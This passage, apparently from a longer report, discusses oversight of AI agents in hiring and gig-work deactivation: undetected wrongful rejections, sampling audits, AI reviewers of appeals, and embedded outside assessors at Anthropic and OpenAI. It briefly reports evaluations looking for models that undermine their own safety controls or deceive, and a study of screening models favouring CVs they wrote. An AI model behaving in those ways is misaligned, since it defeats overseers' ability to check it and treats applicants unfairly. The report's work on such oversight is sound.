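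### When nobody notices the harm

A deactivated driver finds out at once because the app stops offering work. The applicant in the example gets an ordinary rejection and may assume someone else was better qualified. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the central question is whether the person subject to a decision can understand, question and reshape it. Applicants who don't know that a decision rests on a false report can't do any of these things.

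The comparison with deactivation fails most seriously when the people an agent harms don't notice the harm. Nearly every correction described in the disputes began with a worker who noticed it. If a hiring agent rejects 10,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and only two complain and win, every complaint has succeeded but only 2% of the wrongful rejections have been corrected. A better appeals process would not help the other 98 people, because they never complained.

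Some harm has no identifiable victim. Suppose an AI agent ranks job applicants from one district slightly lower, cutting their chance of being hired from 10% to 9%. Among 1,000 applicants from that district, about ten would lose a job they should have got, but nobody could say which ten. Each file would look like a normal rejection, so someone would have to compare many files to see the pattern. Foodinho's scoring of couriers raised a similar difficulty, because a courier offered poor hours couldn't easily tell whether the score was the cause.

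Random checks can find errors that nobody reports. If 1% of rejections are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the checker must also recognise the error, and if checkers spotted only 47.5% of errors, the best result in the LSAT experiment, they would need a sample of about 630 for the same chance of finding one. An employer with 10,000 rejections could check that many, but a small firm might not have enough cases.

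### When AI checks the work or answers the appeal

There appears to be no documented case of an AI system deciding a deactivation appeal alone. The nearest evidence comes from drivers in California and gig workers in India who complained about bots and chat support. Those systems were simple and couldn't change anything, so the complaints are weak evidence about a current AI agent that can read the records and restore an account.

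Such an agent might have done better than the company reviewers in several disputes. For the couple from The Gambia, it could have compared the corrected inspection report with the original. For the driver from Afghanistan, it could have checked whether he had worked on the day of the alleged incident. It could also review every deactivation, including those nobody appeals.

The agent could repeat the first system's mistake. Two copies of the same model may both wrongly treat a middle initial as required on a licence, in which case the second copy's review adds nothing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studies a related problem, whether language models that screen CVs favour CVs they wrote. A reviewing model with that preference might rate a rejection as more convincing because it was argued in the model's own style.

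The Platform Work Directive requires written replies, but AI would also make them less useful as evidence of review. Until recently a detailed letter suggested that someone had read the file, but an AI system can now write one for every refusal in seconds, whether or not anyone has reconsidered the decision.

AI reviewers are easier to test than people. To measure how much an AI reviewer defers to a flag, a company can give it the same 100 files twice, with and without the flag, instead of using two groups of reviewers. It can compare the answers the same day.

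A reasonable arrangement would let AI restore accounts on its own but require a person to confirm every refusal. The directive requires a human decision to restrict or close an account, but not to reopen one. Some cheats would learn to fool the AI, so the platform would still need to check a sample of the restored accounts. A person should decide every case involving a reported assault, because wrongly restoring an account could endanger someone.

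### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers of the underlying models have recently given outsiders access to internal material. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions.

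OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, covering agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that this appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

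The table compares these arrangements with the Dutch data protection authority's investigation of Uber.

| | Dutch authority at Uber | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Agreement | Agreement |
| What outsiders can see | Any information the investigation needs | Roughly what an employee can see | Material within an agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | No veto by agreement | No veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
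| Power to order changes or impose fines | Yes | No | No |

Despite the limits on publication, METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, and Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then at least learn that something is missing. The assessors may publish more than the Dutch authority did when it announced Uber's fine without releasing the full decision or an error rate. They should also be much faster than an investigation that took six years.

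The weakness of these evaluations is that they depend on the company's consent. In September, Gyges objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic later promised not to veto reports, which makes it harder to bury a finding but doesn't answer this objection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

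Funding is another difficulty, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Washington State's driver centre avoids a similar conflict of interest because it is funded by a fee on each trip.

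The assessors also examine a different part of the process than an inspector at Uber would. They study a model and the company that trains it, but a wrongful rejection may depend on an employer's instructions, data and staff. An assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI might find that a model often confuses people who share a name, but only someone with access to the employer's files could identify the applicants it had rejected for that reason.
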